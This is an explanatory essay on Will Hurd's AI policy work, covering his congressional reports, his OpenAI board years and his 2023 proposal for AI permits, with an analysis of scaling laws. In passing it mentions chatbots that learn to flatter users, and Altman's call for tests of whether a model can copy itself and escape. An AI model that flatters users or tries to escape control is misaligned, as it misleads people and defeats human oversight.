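# Will Hurd on AGI risk, AI permits and the governance of OpenAI

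## AI in Congress and in "American Reboot", 2015 to 2022

Will Hurd, a Republican, represented Texas's 23rd congressional district in the U.S. House of Representatives from January 2015 to January 2021. He earned a computer science degree at Texas A&M University in 2000 and then worked for the Central Intelligence Agency until 2009, including as an operations officer in Afghanistan, Pakistan and India. He then became a partner in Crumpton Group, a strategic advisory firm, and a senior adviser to FusionX, a cybersecurity company. He lost a Republican primary runoff for the 23rd district in 2010 and won the seat in 2014. In his first term he chaired the House subcommittee on information technology, a post that rarely goes to a new member. He joined the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in 2021 and ran for president in 2023.

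Much of what Hurd has said about AI since leaving Congress relies on two terms, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and alignment. AGI means AI that can learn and do a wide range of intellectual tasks at or above human level, though Hurd's own definitions vary. Its opposite is narrow AI, which can do only one kind of job, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. Alignment means, as Hurd puts it, making sure that AI follows human intention. This is hard because developers train a system towards a target they can measure, which may not be quite what they want. For instance, a chatbot that learns from users' ratings may learn to flatter them.

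Neither idea featured much in Hurd's work in Congress, which concerned federal spending, competition with China and the AI products of the day.

### The 2018 hearings and "Rise of the Machines"

Hurd's subcommittee held three hearings on AI in the first half of 2018. Hurd (2018), in *Chairman Will Hurd Opening Statement*, set out the plan on 14 February. The subcommittee would hear from outside experts first and federal agencies in March, then discuss in April what government and business should each do. He said that Hollywood had AI wrong and that many people already used it every day, such as in Spotify's song recommendations. He was most excited about its use inside government, to defend infrastructure and do more with less money. He said the goal of the series was to find out what the United States had to do to remain the world leader.

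Hurd and the subcommittee's senior Democrat, Robin Kelly of Illinois, turned the hearings into a white paper, which the House Oversight Committee released on 25 September with *Chairman Hurd and Ranking Member Kelly Release New Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The white paper, *Rise of the Machines* (Hurd and Kelly, 2018), described AI as an immature technology that could still disrupt every sector of society.

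The paper devotes one paragraph to general AI, which it defines as AI that can do more than one task and move between tasks by reasoning. This is a lower bar than AGI because it involves no comparison with human ability. Witnesses had told the legislators that such systems were underdeveloped, and the paper's examples are all of narrow AI. The paper doesn't discuss AGI beyond a definition, and it doesn't discuss alignment at all. That was an ordinary choice for legislators in 2018, though OpenAI, whose stated mission already concerned AGI, had testified at one of the hearings.

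Hurd and Kelly cited studies with widely differing findings on how technology affects jobs. An Oxford study estimated that 47 percent of US employment was at risk, while the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that about 14 percent of jobs across its members were at high risk of automation. A Deloitte study of 140 years of British census data found that new technology had created more jobs than it destroyed. Without trying to resolve these differences, Hurd and Kelly recommended that federal, state and local agencies work with employers, unions and educators on retraining, and that the federal government spend more on AI skills for its own staff.

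Their privacy chapter begins with AI systems' need for large amounts of data. Ben Buchanan, then at Harvard, had warned that hackers could steal this data, the people holding it could misuse it, and it could be reused for purposes nobody agreed to. The example given was the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax, which exposed the data of about 145.5 million Americans. Buchanan wanted companies to build in stricter safeguards. Two other witnesses, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Gary Shapiro of the Consumer Technology Association, preferred rules for each application over one law for all of AI. Hurd and Kelly took a similar position, saying that agencies should work out how existing privacy law applies to AI and update it where necessary.

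Hurd and Kelly went a little further on bias. They cited an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into software that some judges used in bail and sentencing decisions. Among people who did not reoffend, the software had labelled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. Hurd and Kelly concluded that any agency using AI for consequential decisions about people should make sure the algorithms are accountable and open to inspection. This is the paper's firmest demand, and it applies to government users, not to the companies that build the systems.

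The chapter on malicious use comes closest to Hurd's later subject. It draws on a report co-written by OpenAI, which forecast cyberattacks that would be more effective, better targeted and harder to trace. The chapter also describes faked videos of people saying things they never said, and an experiment in which researchers made a self-driving car's software misread a stop sign by putting a few stickers on it. In each case, a person uses AI to cause the harm. The chapter's only recommendation is that government must consider such uses and prepare for them.

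Hurd and Kelly modeled their approach to regulation on the 1990s, when the federal government mostly left the internet alone. They said officials should first ask whether existing rules already cover a given risk, and only then consider changing or adding to them. They also wanted a widely accepted standard for measuring the safety and security of AI products before any new regulation, and named the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, as a key player in developing one. They did not propose that NIST approve AI systems or that developers need permission to release them.

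Their chief recommendation was a steady increase in federal research spending. They pointed to China, whose research spending had grown by 200 percent between 2000 and 2015. They also asked the Senate to pass a bill opening government data to the public, and proposed a prize competition like the Pentagon's races for driverless cars. No vehicle got further than 7.5 miles in the first race, but five finished a 132-mile course eighteen months later.

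### The national strategy of 2020

Hurd announced a larger project with Kelly in October 2019. They would work with the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, on a national AI strategy for Congress, according to the center's *BPC Announces New AI Initiative*. Martijn Rasser of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, gave a reason for such a strategy in *Congress pushes piecemeal AI bills two lawmakers press cohesive strategy* (2020), on the site of the Office of Rep. Robin Kelly, where he called Congress's AI work "very much piecemeal". Rasser was not a neutral observer, since his organisation helped write one of the papers that followed.

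These four papers all date from 2020. The Bipartisan Policy Center and its partners wrote them "in consultation with" the two members, so they are weaker evidence of Hurd's personal views than the 2018 paper. In *Acknowledgements for AI Whitepapers*, the center thanked nine companies for funding the work, including Amazon and Palantir, which sell computing and data services to the government and stood to gain from more federal spending on AI.

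The first paper, the Bipartisan Policy Center's *AI and the Workforce*, has 25 recommendations. The center wanted Congress to create Lifelong Learning Accounts. Workers and their employers would both pay into these, as with retirement accounts, and workers would draw on the money for training. The center also proposed a tax credit for employers who train staff, a trial of federal Pell Grants for short job courses, and incentives for AI researchers to teach, because universities were losing them to industry.

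The Bipartisan Policy Center worked with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology on the second paper, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2020). It comes closer than anything else in Hurd's congressional record to discussing AI that fails by itself. Machine learning systems are brittle, meaning they break down in unexpected ways on unfamiliar inputs, and opaque, meaning even experts struggle to see how they reach an answer. The military's usual method of testing everything before use does not work on these systems because they have too many possible outputs to check. The two centers therefore recommended that defence and intelligence agencies keep such systems out of safety-critical work until they became far more reliable, that NIST lead the search for better tests, and that the United States talk to China and Russia about AI safety and crisis communications.

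The same paper sets out a detailed plan for export controls, the legal limits on sending sensitive technology abroad. China could not build the machines that make advanced chips, and nearly all the specialised machines came from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. If those three countries refused licences by default for equipment at or below the 45-nanometre threshold, China would have to run AI on 65-nanometre chips, at 25 times the cost of using the best chips available. Regulators had been deciding case by case and approving most applications, and China had reached 14 nanometres. The threshold came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls. Hurd had earlier opposed applying that agreement to cybersecurity technology, but the two positions are compatible because a few large machines are much easier to control than code.

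The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Cementing American Artificial Intelligence Leadership*, produced in partnership with the Center for a New American Security, called for federal AI research spending to double immediately and reach $25 billion a year by fiscal 2025. That would be roughly a fivefold increase, since unclassified defence spending on AI research was then about $4 billion and the civilian request was nearly $1 billion. The paper also recommended a shared national pool of computing power and data, because universities could no longer afford to train large models.

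The last paper dealt with fairness, bias and privacy. In *New BPC Report Explores AI & Ethics*, the Bipartisan Policy Center quoted Hurd on why he cared about these issues. He argued that Americans should lead in AI because whoever leads will write its rules, and he treated that leadership as the way to secure ethical AI.

On 16 September 2020 Hurd introduced House Concurrent Resolution 116, which would have expressed "the sense of Congress" on the principles behind a national AI strategy, without the force of law. Ripon Advance reported in *Hurd pushes for national AI strategy* that his office counted 78 specific actions across the four papers. If the office simply added up the numbered recommendations, the total includes repeats, because at least three appear in both the research paper and the security paper.

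The concurrent resolution needed approval from both chambers but never left the House. It had 14 cosponsors, eight Democrats and six Republicans, according to ProPublica's *H.CON.RES.116* (2020). LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2020) lists it as dead after referral to six committees. On 4 December, Hurd and Kelly tried again by introducing House Resolution 1250, which needed only the House's approval. Four days later, the House took it from the same six committees by unanimous consent, as the Congressional Record's *Expressing the Sense of the House of Representatives* shows. The House then agreed to it without objection, according to ProPublica's *H.RES.1250* (2020), so there is no count of who was in favour.

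The trade outlet MeriTalk, in *National AI Strategy Bill Clears the House*, called the resolution non-binding and reported that it included the 78 actions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 1250* (2020), as adopted, has about 50 by a clause-by-clause count, and most are vaguer than the originals. The House replaced the $25 billion with a statement that the government should increase its investment, and it dropped the learning accounts. It described export controls as an important tool but left out the default refusal of licences. The safety proposals fared somewhat better. The House kept the proposed talks with China and Russia, and the advice to use AI on non-critical tasks until it is reliable enough for more.

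In his floor speech that day, Hurd warned that if the United States did not lead in AI, Mandarin and the yuan could displace English and the dollar in the world economy (Congressional Record, 2020). He cited Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever masters AI will master the world, but did not discuss safety.

### First hearing, first strategy

In *Dedicated to a better America*, the biography on his website, Will Hurd claims to have convened Congress's "first-ever hearing on Artificial Intelligence" in February 2018. Kelly made the same claim on the House floor in December 2020. The claim is wrong. At the end of their own white paper, Hurd and Kelly had counted six congressional hearings on AI up to then, including two that the Senate Commerce Committee held in 2016 and 2017. Axios had to correct its 2023 story *First AI plan in Republican primary* on this point. Hurd did chair the first AI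 hearing in the House, as the white paper's list supports.

The strategy is the more serious case. On the same web page, Will Hurd lists "a national strategy for Artificial Intelligence" among the legislation he got signed into law and refers to its "enactment". No president signed it, because a House resolution goes to neither the Senate nor the White House. Even the concurrent version would not have been law. It is also not quite a strategy, since the House endorsed principles that "should guide" one. At Dartmouth College in July 2023, Hurd more accurately described it as a House resolution but still called it "a national strategy", the Valley News (2023) reported. His claim in September 2020 was more modest. He said that quick passage would give the next couple of Congresses a framework for debating the specifics, according to *National AI strategy resolution could pass during lame duck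 session* (2020), from the Office of Rep. Robin Kelly.

One proposal from the 2018 paper did become law. Hurd and Kelly had urged the Senate to pass an open-data bill, which became title II of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018, and in 2020 the House asked agencies to implement it. But the House had passed the bill unanimously the year before the white paper came out, so Hurd and Kelly can claim at most to have helped it pass. Congress also created a national AI initiative in the defence act that became law on 1 January 2021. The initiative came from a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020), which Eddie Bernice Johnson, Frank Lucas and four others, not including Hurd, had introduced six months before his first resolution. The act and his resolution overlap in subject, but there is no evidence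 in the record that any provision of the act came from the resolution.

### "American Reboot"

Simon & Schuster published Hurd's book, *American Reboot: An Idealist's Guide to Getting Big Things Done*, on 29 March 2022. On his website, Hurd describes it as part memoir, with stories from his childhood in an interracial Texas family and his time in the CIA and Congress, and part plan for a country stuck in political division. He doesn't mention AI or China there, though he already had a position on both. At an August 2020 event, which the Bipartisan Policy Center transcribed in *An AI National Strategy for Congress* (2020), he asked whether the country could take advantage of the technology before it takes advantage of us, then said he wanted English and the dollar to stay dominant. He reused the line about taking advantage of technology in his 2023 campaign, when he also spoke of a "Cold War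 with China". When the book came out, he had been on OpenAI's board for most of a year.

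## On OpenAI's board, 2021 to 2023

Hurd joined OpenAI's board on 3 May 2021, becoming a director of a charity that controlled a business. OpenAI's founders had set it up as a nonprofit in 2015, and the nonprofit later created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors such as Microsoft. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* lists OpenAI's articles of incorporation among the court exhibits. Under those articles, OpenAI existed "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" and was "not organized for the private gain of any person".

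Those exhibits come from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who accused chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman of betraying that purpose. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that the judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict against Musk and dismissed his claims. At the trial, held in Oakland in spring 2026, several of Hurd's fellow directors testified about the years he served with them.

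According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert witness, told the jury that a nonprofit has no owners, so its directors owe their loyalty to its mission. He said they oversee the people who run the organisation, choose the chief executive and can dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. Tasha McCauley, a director from 2018 to 2023, testified that OpenAI's structure was meant "to resist pressure from investors". The structure also required the company's leaders to keep the board informed, and by November 2023 she and other directors doubted that they could trust what Altman told them.

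### Hurd's appointment and colleagues

In its announcement, OpenAI (2021) said that its goal required expertise in public policy as well as technology. It cited Hurd's three terms in Congress and his "bipartisan legislation outlining a national strategy", meaning the non-binding House resolution. Altman praised his grasp of both AI and policy, and Brockman said that "AI public policy expert" was not a common title. Hurd said he had been "blown away" by OpenAI's scientific advances. He was by then a managing director at the investment bank Allen & Company.

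In *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, Loeber used tax filings and archived web pages to work out who served with Hurd. Three directors worked at OpenAI: Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The outside directors were McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk; and Holden Karnofsky, founder of Open Philanthropy, a funder that had given OpenAI $30 million. Karnofsky left that autumn because his wife was helping to start a rival, Anthropic.

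Helen Toner had joined in September. She worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which had helped write the 2020 national security paper for Hurd and Kelly. After she joined and Karnofsky left, the board had nine members until 2023.

### The GPT-4 briefing

Hurd described those years in *I Was on the Board of OpenAI*, a January 2024 article in Politico Magazine that argued for tighter control of AI. He wrote that one briefing "freaked" him out, which had happened only once before in his more than two decades of national security work. The briefing was his first look at the model OpenAI later named GPT-4, which he took for the first step towards AGI. He gave no date, but it must have been before OpenAI released the model in March 2023. He also did not describe what the model did, so his reaction is poor evidence of what GPT-4 could do.

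Hurd also wrote that a "supermajority" of the board's conversations concerned safety and alignment. The directors had other business too. According to Local News Matters (2026), Zilis testified that she voted for a 2023 deal in which Microsoft invested $10 billion. She also described a proposal to buy energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had a financial interest. The two men disclosed this and did not vote, but the idea still gave her a bad feeling. None of this contradicts Hurd, since even a large deal may take up little of a board's time, but only the minutes could confirm the proportion he gave.

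### "Mathematical certainty"

Hurd claims that at every meeting OpenAI's engineers could demonstrate future advances in AI "with mathematical certainty", but he doesn't say how. They most likely showed the board scaling laws, which predict a model's training error from the computing power used to train it, though this is only an inference. OpenAI researchers had published such laws in 2020, the year before he joined the board.

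A language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Its error, which researchers call loss, is high when it gave little probability to the word that actually came next. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives this formula for the loss at the end of training:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here C is computing power, and engineers find a, b and c by fitting the curve to models they have already trained. Since b is negative, the first term shrinks as computing power grows. The last term, c, is the error that no amount of computing power removes, because text is never fully predictable.

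OpenAI did not publish its constants, but an invented value shows how the formula works. If b were −0.1, each tenfold increase in computing power would cut the first term by about 21 percent. Four such increases, or 10,000 times the computing power, would cut it by about 60 percent. OpenAI fitted the curve to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, it used the curve to predict the model's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data, and the prediction was very close.

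A director who kept seeing new models' loss match predictions made in advance might well have called that mathematical certainty. But it is an empirical pattern, with no proof that it must continue, and loss is not the same as ability.

OpenAI did manage to forecast one ability, programming. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI used models with at most a thousandth of the computing power to predict its success rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The engineers left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Their forecasts were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

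The same report concedes that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict" and gives the example of a test called Hindsight Neglect. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the model has to determine whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. A bet with a 90 percent chance of losing $100 and a 10 percent chance of winning $10 is a bad one, even if the bettor happens to win. The test first gives the model worked examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost, so the model can easily learn to go by the result instead of the odds. Larger models had been doing worse on this test than smaller ones, so anyone extending the trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but GPT-4 reversed it.

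GPT-4's exam results were also uneven. It scored at about the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam, up from about the 10th for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. On the Advanced Placement exam in English literature, which American students take at the end of high school, it got the same low mark as GPT-3.5.

Part of the reason is how tests are scored. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes the trouble with multiple-choice tests to the probability a model assigns to wrong answers. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 20 to 30 percent, but raises that of one wrong answer from 15 to 35 percent. It now gets the question wrong, even though it has become better at predicting the correct text.

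Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On others it jumped suddenly, got worse or showed no trend. But *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work in which accuracy followed simple laws under controlled conditions. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same loss and the same training data have the same abilities, even when those abilities are hard to predict.

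If Hurd saw scaling laws, he was right that OpenAI could forecast something with great precision. The directors could have learned from such a curve that the next model would be better at predicting text, and perhaps at programming, but not whether it would pass the bar exam or help someone carry out a cyberattack. A board worried about safety most needs to know whether a model would help with an attack.

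### What other directors said

Toner's account of the same board is much less reassuring. In a May 2024 interview on The TED AI Show, a podcast, she said that Altman had for years withheld information from the directors and in some cases lied to them. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, quoted her on the November 2022 launch: "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." In a transcript of the episode, *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*, she also said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it basically impossible for directors to judge how well those processes worked.

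She repeated much of this under oath. She testified that Altman had not given the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products, according to Local News Matters. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), covering the trial for The Verge, reported her view that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear way to test for safety. This does not contradict the idea of mathematical certainty, because she was talking about how models behave, which the loss curve does not show.

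Toner had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, so she had a decision to defend, but Zilis supported her on ChatGPT. Zilis testified that she and the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about OpenAI launching something on that scale without telling the directors, as Robertson and colleagues reported. She is not neutral either, since she works for Musk and has four children with him, but she considered Altman a friend and sent him a kind message after his dismissal. When Musk's lawyer put it to Altman that people he had done business with called him deceptive and a liar, he replied, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

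Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, added details about GPT-4 in a 2025 book on Altman and OpenAI. The education company DeepLearning.AI summarized an excerpt in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint committee, the Deployment Safety Board, to review risky models before release. In winter 2022 Altman told the directors that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and Altman did not tell the board. According to Windows Central, an employee told one independent director about the test after a board meeting that Altman had attended.

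Most of this is compatible with what Hurd wrote. He described what the directors discussed, while Toner and Hagey addressed whether the directors received accurate information. A board can spend most of its time on safety and still have bad information. If Toner is right, some of the discussions that impressed Hurd relied on false reports from management. He may not have known this in January 2024, four months before Toner's interview.

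The ChatGPT launch is harder to explain in this way. If Zilis meant "entire board" literally, Hurd was among the directors who objected to it. He did not mention the episode in his article, where he wrote that the board took the dangers of AGI very seriously. Toner might agree with him about the board, but they differ on management. Hurd credited OpenAI's engineers with near-perfect foresight, while Toner thought the chief executive could not be relied on to report which safety checks a model had passed.

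There is also some doubt about how well the directors knew GPT-4. Local News Matters reported that Toner said the board did not know about GPT-4's release beforehand, but other coverage says her complaint was about ChatGPT. The writer Gwern summarises an account by one of GPT-4's testers, who found that the board had not tried the model before its early release. Gwern's summary is second-hand, and neither report rules out Hurd's briefing, because directors can watch a demonstration without using the model or hearing when it will come out.

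The trial reports from The Verge, Local News Matters and The Mendocino Voice do not name Hurd, and neither does DeepLearning.AI's summary of Hagey. His own article is therefore the main source on his time as a director.

### Three departures in 2023

Hurd wrote that he stepped down on 1 June 2023 to seek the Republican presidential nomination. Fortune (2023) reported that he launched his campaign on 22 June. The news of his exit came only on 13 July, in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loses Director With Exit of Republican Hopeful Hurd* (2023), and Loeber gives that as the date he resigned. The simplest explanation is that he left in June and the public found out in July. If he stayed until July, he was both a candidate and an OpenAI director for three weeks. US tax law bars charities such as OpenAI's nonprofit from taking part in election campaigns. A reader commenting on Loeber's timeline argued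 that this practically forced him to leave, although the law does not stop a charity's director from running for office in a personal capacity.

Hurd was the third director to leave that year. Hoffman announced in March that he was leaving because of conflicts with his investments, though his LinkedIn profile dates his exit to January. The same commenter, citing the news site Semafor, said Altman had pushed Hoffman out. Zilis also left in March, because Musk was building a competitor. She texted a friend that when "the father of your babies starts a competitive effort" and plans to recruit from OpenAI, "there is nothing to be done", according to Hinchliffe (2026), in *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood*.

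OpenAI filled none of the three seats, which left three insiders, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, and three outsiders, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. In November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman. Loeber thinks this would have been less likely if even one of the three departed directors had stayed. Four votes would still have been a simple majority on a board of seven, so a seventh director would have had to change the mind of one of the four to prevent the dismissal. On the old board of nine, the four would have been one vote short of a majority.

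## The 2023 campaign plan and the proposal for AI permits

Hurd announced on 22 June 2023 that he was running for the Republican presidential nomination, the last candidate to enter the race. The Valley News reported that in mid-July he had the support of 1 percent of New Hampshire's primary voters, against 37 percent for Donald Trump, and 0 percent nationally. *Statement by Will Hurd on the Campaign's Next Steps* (Hurd, 2023) reports that he had reached 3 percent in New Hampshire polling by late September. He missed both Republican debates held during his campaign, then withdrew on 9 October and endorsed Nikki Haley, according to Ballotpedia's *Will Hurd presidential campaign, 2024*.

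Hurd campaigned on AI even though few voters were asking about it. In July he spent most of an hour at Dartmouth College discussing it and said that "regulation is needed in this case". When a reporter asked whether voters shared his concern, he replied that his job was to talk about what was actually important.

On 20 September, Hurd published an AI plan, the first from any Republican candidate, according to Axios. Its three parts covered regulation, the workforce and national security. He dropped out of the race nineteen days later but reused the regulatory part in his January 2024 article for Politico Magazine, which covers it in more detail.

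The call for permits was new for Hurd. In January 2023, while still an OpenAI director, he had asked in *What Does AI Stand For?* (Hurd, 2023) for legislators who understand technology, a law giving people ownership of their data, no legal exemptions for AI, and coding lessons for children. He did not mention permits in the essay, even when he updated it a year later.

### Jobs, China and the border

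In *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence*, the campaign's web page on the plan, Hurd warned that AI threatens 85 million jobs worldwide. He proposed teaching coding and data analytics from middle school onwards, using AI in government to serve the public better, and letting people of any age use it as a tutor. He left out the learning accounts and employer tax credits of the 2020 workforce paper, so workers who lost their jobs to AI would get little help beyond AI tutoring. Patty Anderson, a labour economist who heard him at Dartmouth, doubted the premise, telling the Valley News that the makers of buggy whips had found new jobs when cars came along.

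China was Hurd's main reason for urgency. He described a "technology Cold War" between the United States and China, whose winner would shape global markets and norms for the rest of the century. In his January 2023 essay, he warned that the Chinese government could take the data of people who use TikTok, a video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, and train algorithms to spread propaganda about America's failings. The essay lists fines and settlements over TikTok's handling of personal data, but these concern privacy and don't show that China had done what Hurd described.

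In the national security part of the plan, Hurd called for the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI quickly, for closer work with allies, and for better ways to measure how advanced foreign AI is. He also wanted "strict regulations" on exports of sensitive AI technology. He didn't name any products or countries, although the 2020 security paper had discussed chip-making machines in detail. The Biden administration had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and Hurd didn't say what he would add to those restrictions.

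He also wanted AI to help the border patrol monitor "every mile of our border", using both current technologies and ones "that don't yet exist". He set no limits on what the government could do with the recordings. That is hard to reconcile with his statement in *National Cybersecurity, AI, and Congress*, a Harvard Political Review interview, that "we should be protecting privacy at all costs". Such a system would record people crossing illegally and also border residents, including those in his old district, which ran along hundreds of miles of the Mexican border.

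### Existing law and payment for creators

Hurd's first regulatory proposal was to give AI no exemption from existing law. He gave the example of banking, where both the company that builds an AI tool and the bank that uses it would have to follow banking law. His 2018 white paper also started from existing rules.

He justified the proposal by pointing to two past mistakes. In *I Was on the Board of OpenAI*, he argued that cybercrime is so costly partly because legislators and courts do not treat software as a product. Makers of physical products face strict liability, so they must pay for harm caused by a defect even if they were not careless. He also blamed Congress for exempting social media from rules that bind newspapers and broadcasters. He was probably referring to Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post.

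The software example undermines his proposal. AI is software, so if the law does not hold software makers strictly liable, applying existing law to AI will not make its developers strictly liable either. Congress would have to change the law to do that, and Hurd asked only that AI follow existing law. His banking example has a similar problem, because banking law mostly applies to banks, and holding the developer of a general-purpose chatbot to it would often require new law.

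Hurd also wrote that Americans would lose $10.5 trillion to cybercrime in 2025. That can't be right, because it would be about $31,000 per person and roughly a third of the country's annual economic output. He appears to have mistaken a worldwide estimate for an American one, since the research firm Cybersecurity Ventures had forecast the same sum as the global cost of cybercrime that year. His point about liability doesn't depend on the number.

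The second proposal was that creators should be paid when AI companies use their work. The campaign plan also called for protecting people's names, images and likenesses from deepfakes, a measure the 2024 article leaves out. In the article, Hurd compared AI to an author who uses material from his blog "beyond the legal doctrine of fair use" and so owes him royalties. He said the design software companies Adobe and Canva already let creators earn royalties, and argued that payment would maintain the supply of good training data.

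Fair use is the American rule that lets people copy some protected work without permission, and AI companies argue that it covers training. Hurd's rule would give creators nothing for training if courts agree, and creators can already sue if courts disagree. He also did not settle what the payment would be for. He wrote of work that appears in "AI-generated content", but a language model learns from billions of pages, and developers can rarely tell which of them produced a given answer. Paying for training data would avoid this problem, because a developer can keep a list of what it used.

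### How a permit would work

Hurd discussed permits in two sentences of his campaign plan. He wrote that powerful AI models should need a permit, just as a company needs one to build a nuclear power plant or a parking lot. He didn't say which agency would issue the permits or what threshold a model would have to meet to need one. Nextgov's *GOP presidential hopeful Hurd campaigns on AI policy* described the idea as permits for large language models to operate in select fields, though Hurd hadn't mentioned language models or particular fields.

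In the 2024 article, Hurd proposed that the White House first bring people together to define "really powerful AI". He recommended judging systems mainly by how autonomously they act and make decisions, especially where those decisions affect people's rights, safety or privacy. He would also consider whether a system processes large amounts of personal data and how easily someone could misuse it. Any developer whose model met the definition would then have to get a permit from NIST before releasing it to the public. He told the Harvard Political Review that the process should be quick and should start when a developer introduces a system into society, not during training.

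Hurd did not say which tests NIST would run, when it could refuse a permit, how long it could take to decide, or whether a developer could appeal.

The definition is also hard to apply because Hurd did not say whether a model must meet all of his criteria or only one. A bank's loan-scoring program may handle a great deal of personal data and make decisions that matter to people, even if the bank could train it on a laptop. A frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, might qualify mainly because it is easy to misuse. Requiring all the criteria would exclude some dangerous models, while requiring only one would leave NIST to deal with a huge number of ordinary programs.

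Autonomy is an especially awkward test because it depends partly on what customers do with a model. A chatbot that only answers questions becomes much more autonomous when someone connects it to an email account and a credit card. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, raises a related objection to any regulation of individual models, because powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software and hardware. But it also warns that regulating how AI is used can burden businesses even more. Hurd's proposal combines the two approaches, since he would define powerful AI largely by its use but make the developer apply for a permit before anyone has used it.

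President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 used a simpler measure, requiring companies to tell the government about any model that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. A developer can work out in advance whether a model will exceed this threshold, but a model below it may still be dangerous. Outside estimates put the computation used to train GPT-4, the model that had alarmed Hurd, at about a fifth of the threshold.

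Hurd instead complained that the order amounted to "if you are doing something interesting in AI let Uncle Sam know". This was a fair description of its main demand on developers. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) notes that frontier labs had to share their safety test results with the government but did not have to wait for its approval.

Hurd's idea was closer to Sam Altman's proposal at a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, when Hurd was still on OpenAI's board. Altman wanted a new agency to license AI above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licences. He also called for independent audits and tests for specific dangers, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape. The Washington Examiner's *Hurd leaps ahead in 2024 election with proposed plan for 'harnessing' AI* noted that both men wanted licensing. Altman's version was more complete,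 because Hurd said nothing about audits or revoking permits. Altman later moved away from the idea. At a 2025 Senate hearing he suggested that industry could work out the right standards itself, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Hurd's choice of NIST would avoid the need for a new agency, but NIST develops standards and measurements and has no power to license AI models. Congress would have to give it that power, along with staff to test models and enforce decisions. Writing the rules quickly might also require legislation, because federal agencies usually have to publish draft rules and invite comments. By the time they finish, developers may have moved on to much more capable models.

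The timing of the permit weakens Hurd's comparison with nuclear power. A company needs permission before it starts building a reactor, but under his proposal a developer could build a dangerous model and use it internally for months without a permit. During that time hackers could steal the model or employees could misuse it.

The permit rule in Hurd's 2024 article has another gap, as the case of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview shows. In April 2026 Anthropic was so worried about the model's hacking ability that it delayed a general release and gave it only to selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, so that they could prepare defences, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. The model would almost certainly count as easy to misuse, but the 2024 article requires a permit only before release "to the public", so Anthropic would not have needed one. It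 might have needed one under the looser wording of the Harvard interview, since giving a model to some of the world's largest companies arguably introduces it into society. Hurd could defend the narrower rule by arguing that a limited release is a sensible precaution. But the developer alone would then choose who gets the model and how to protect it, even though Hurd wrote that the governance of AGI "can't be left to the whims of a few people".

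### Incumbents and China

Critics of licensing often argue that it protects large companies, because they can best afford the lawyers and tests. The objection is awkward for Hurd, who had just helped govern one of those companies. When the Harvard Political Review asked him about monopoly in AI, he replied that the number of competing models was growing and that generative AI might become a commodity, "almost like cloud computing". His reply doesn't show how permits would affect competition, because it describes a market without them. Cloud computing is also a poor example, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate it.

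A better reply for Hurd is that a quick process, which he has called for, would cost small companies less. He could also say that a high threshold would spare most of them, but he has not made that argument, and his broad criteria could easily catch small firms. In 2024 he added that standards should be "agreed upon", without saying who would have to agree. Publishing the rules would also help. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes how the Trump administration kept its rules for reviewing frontier models secret. Only big companies had read them, and open-source developers were largely left out.

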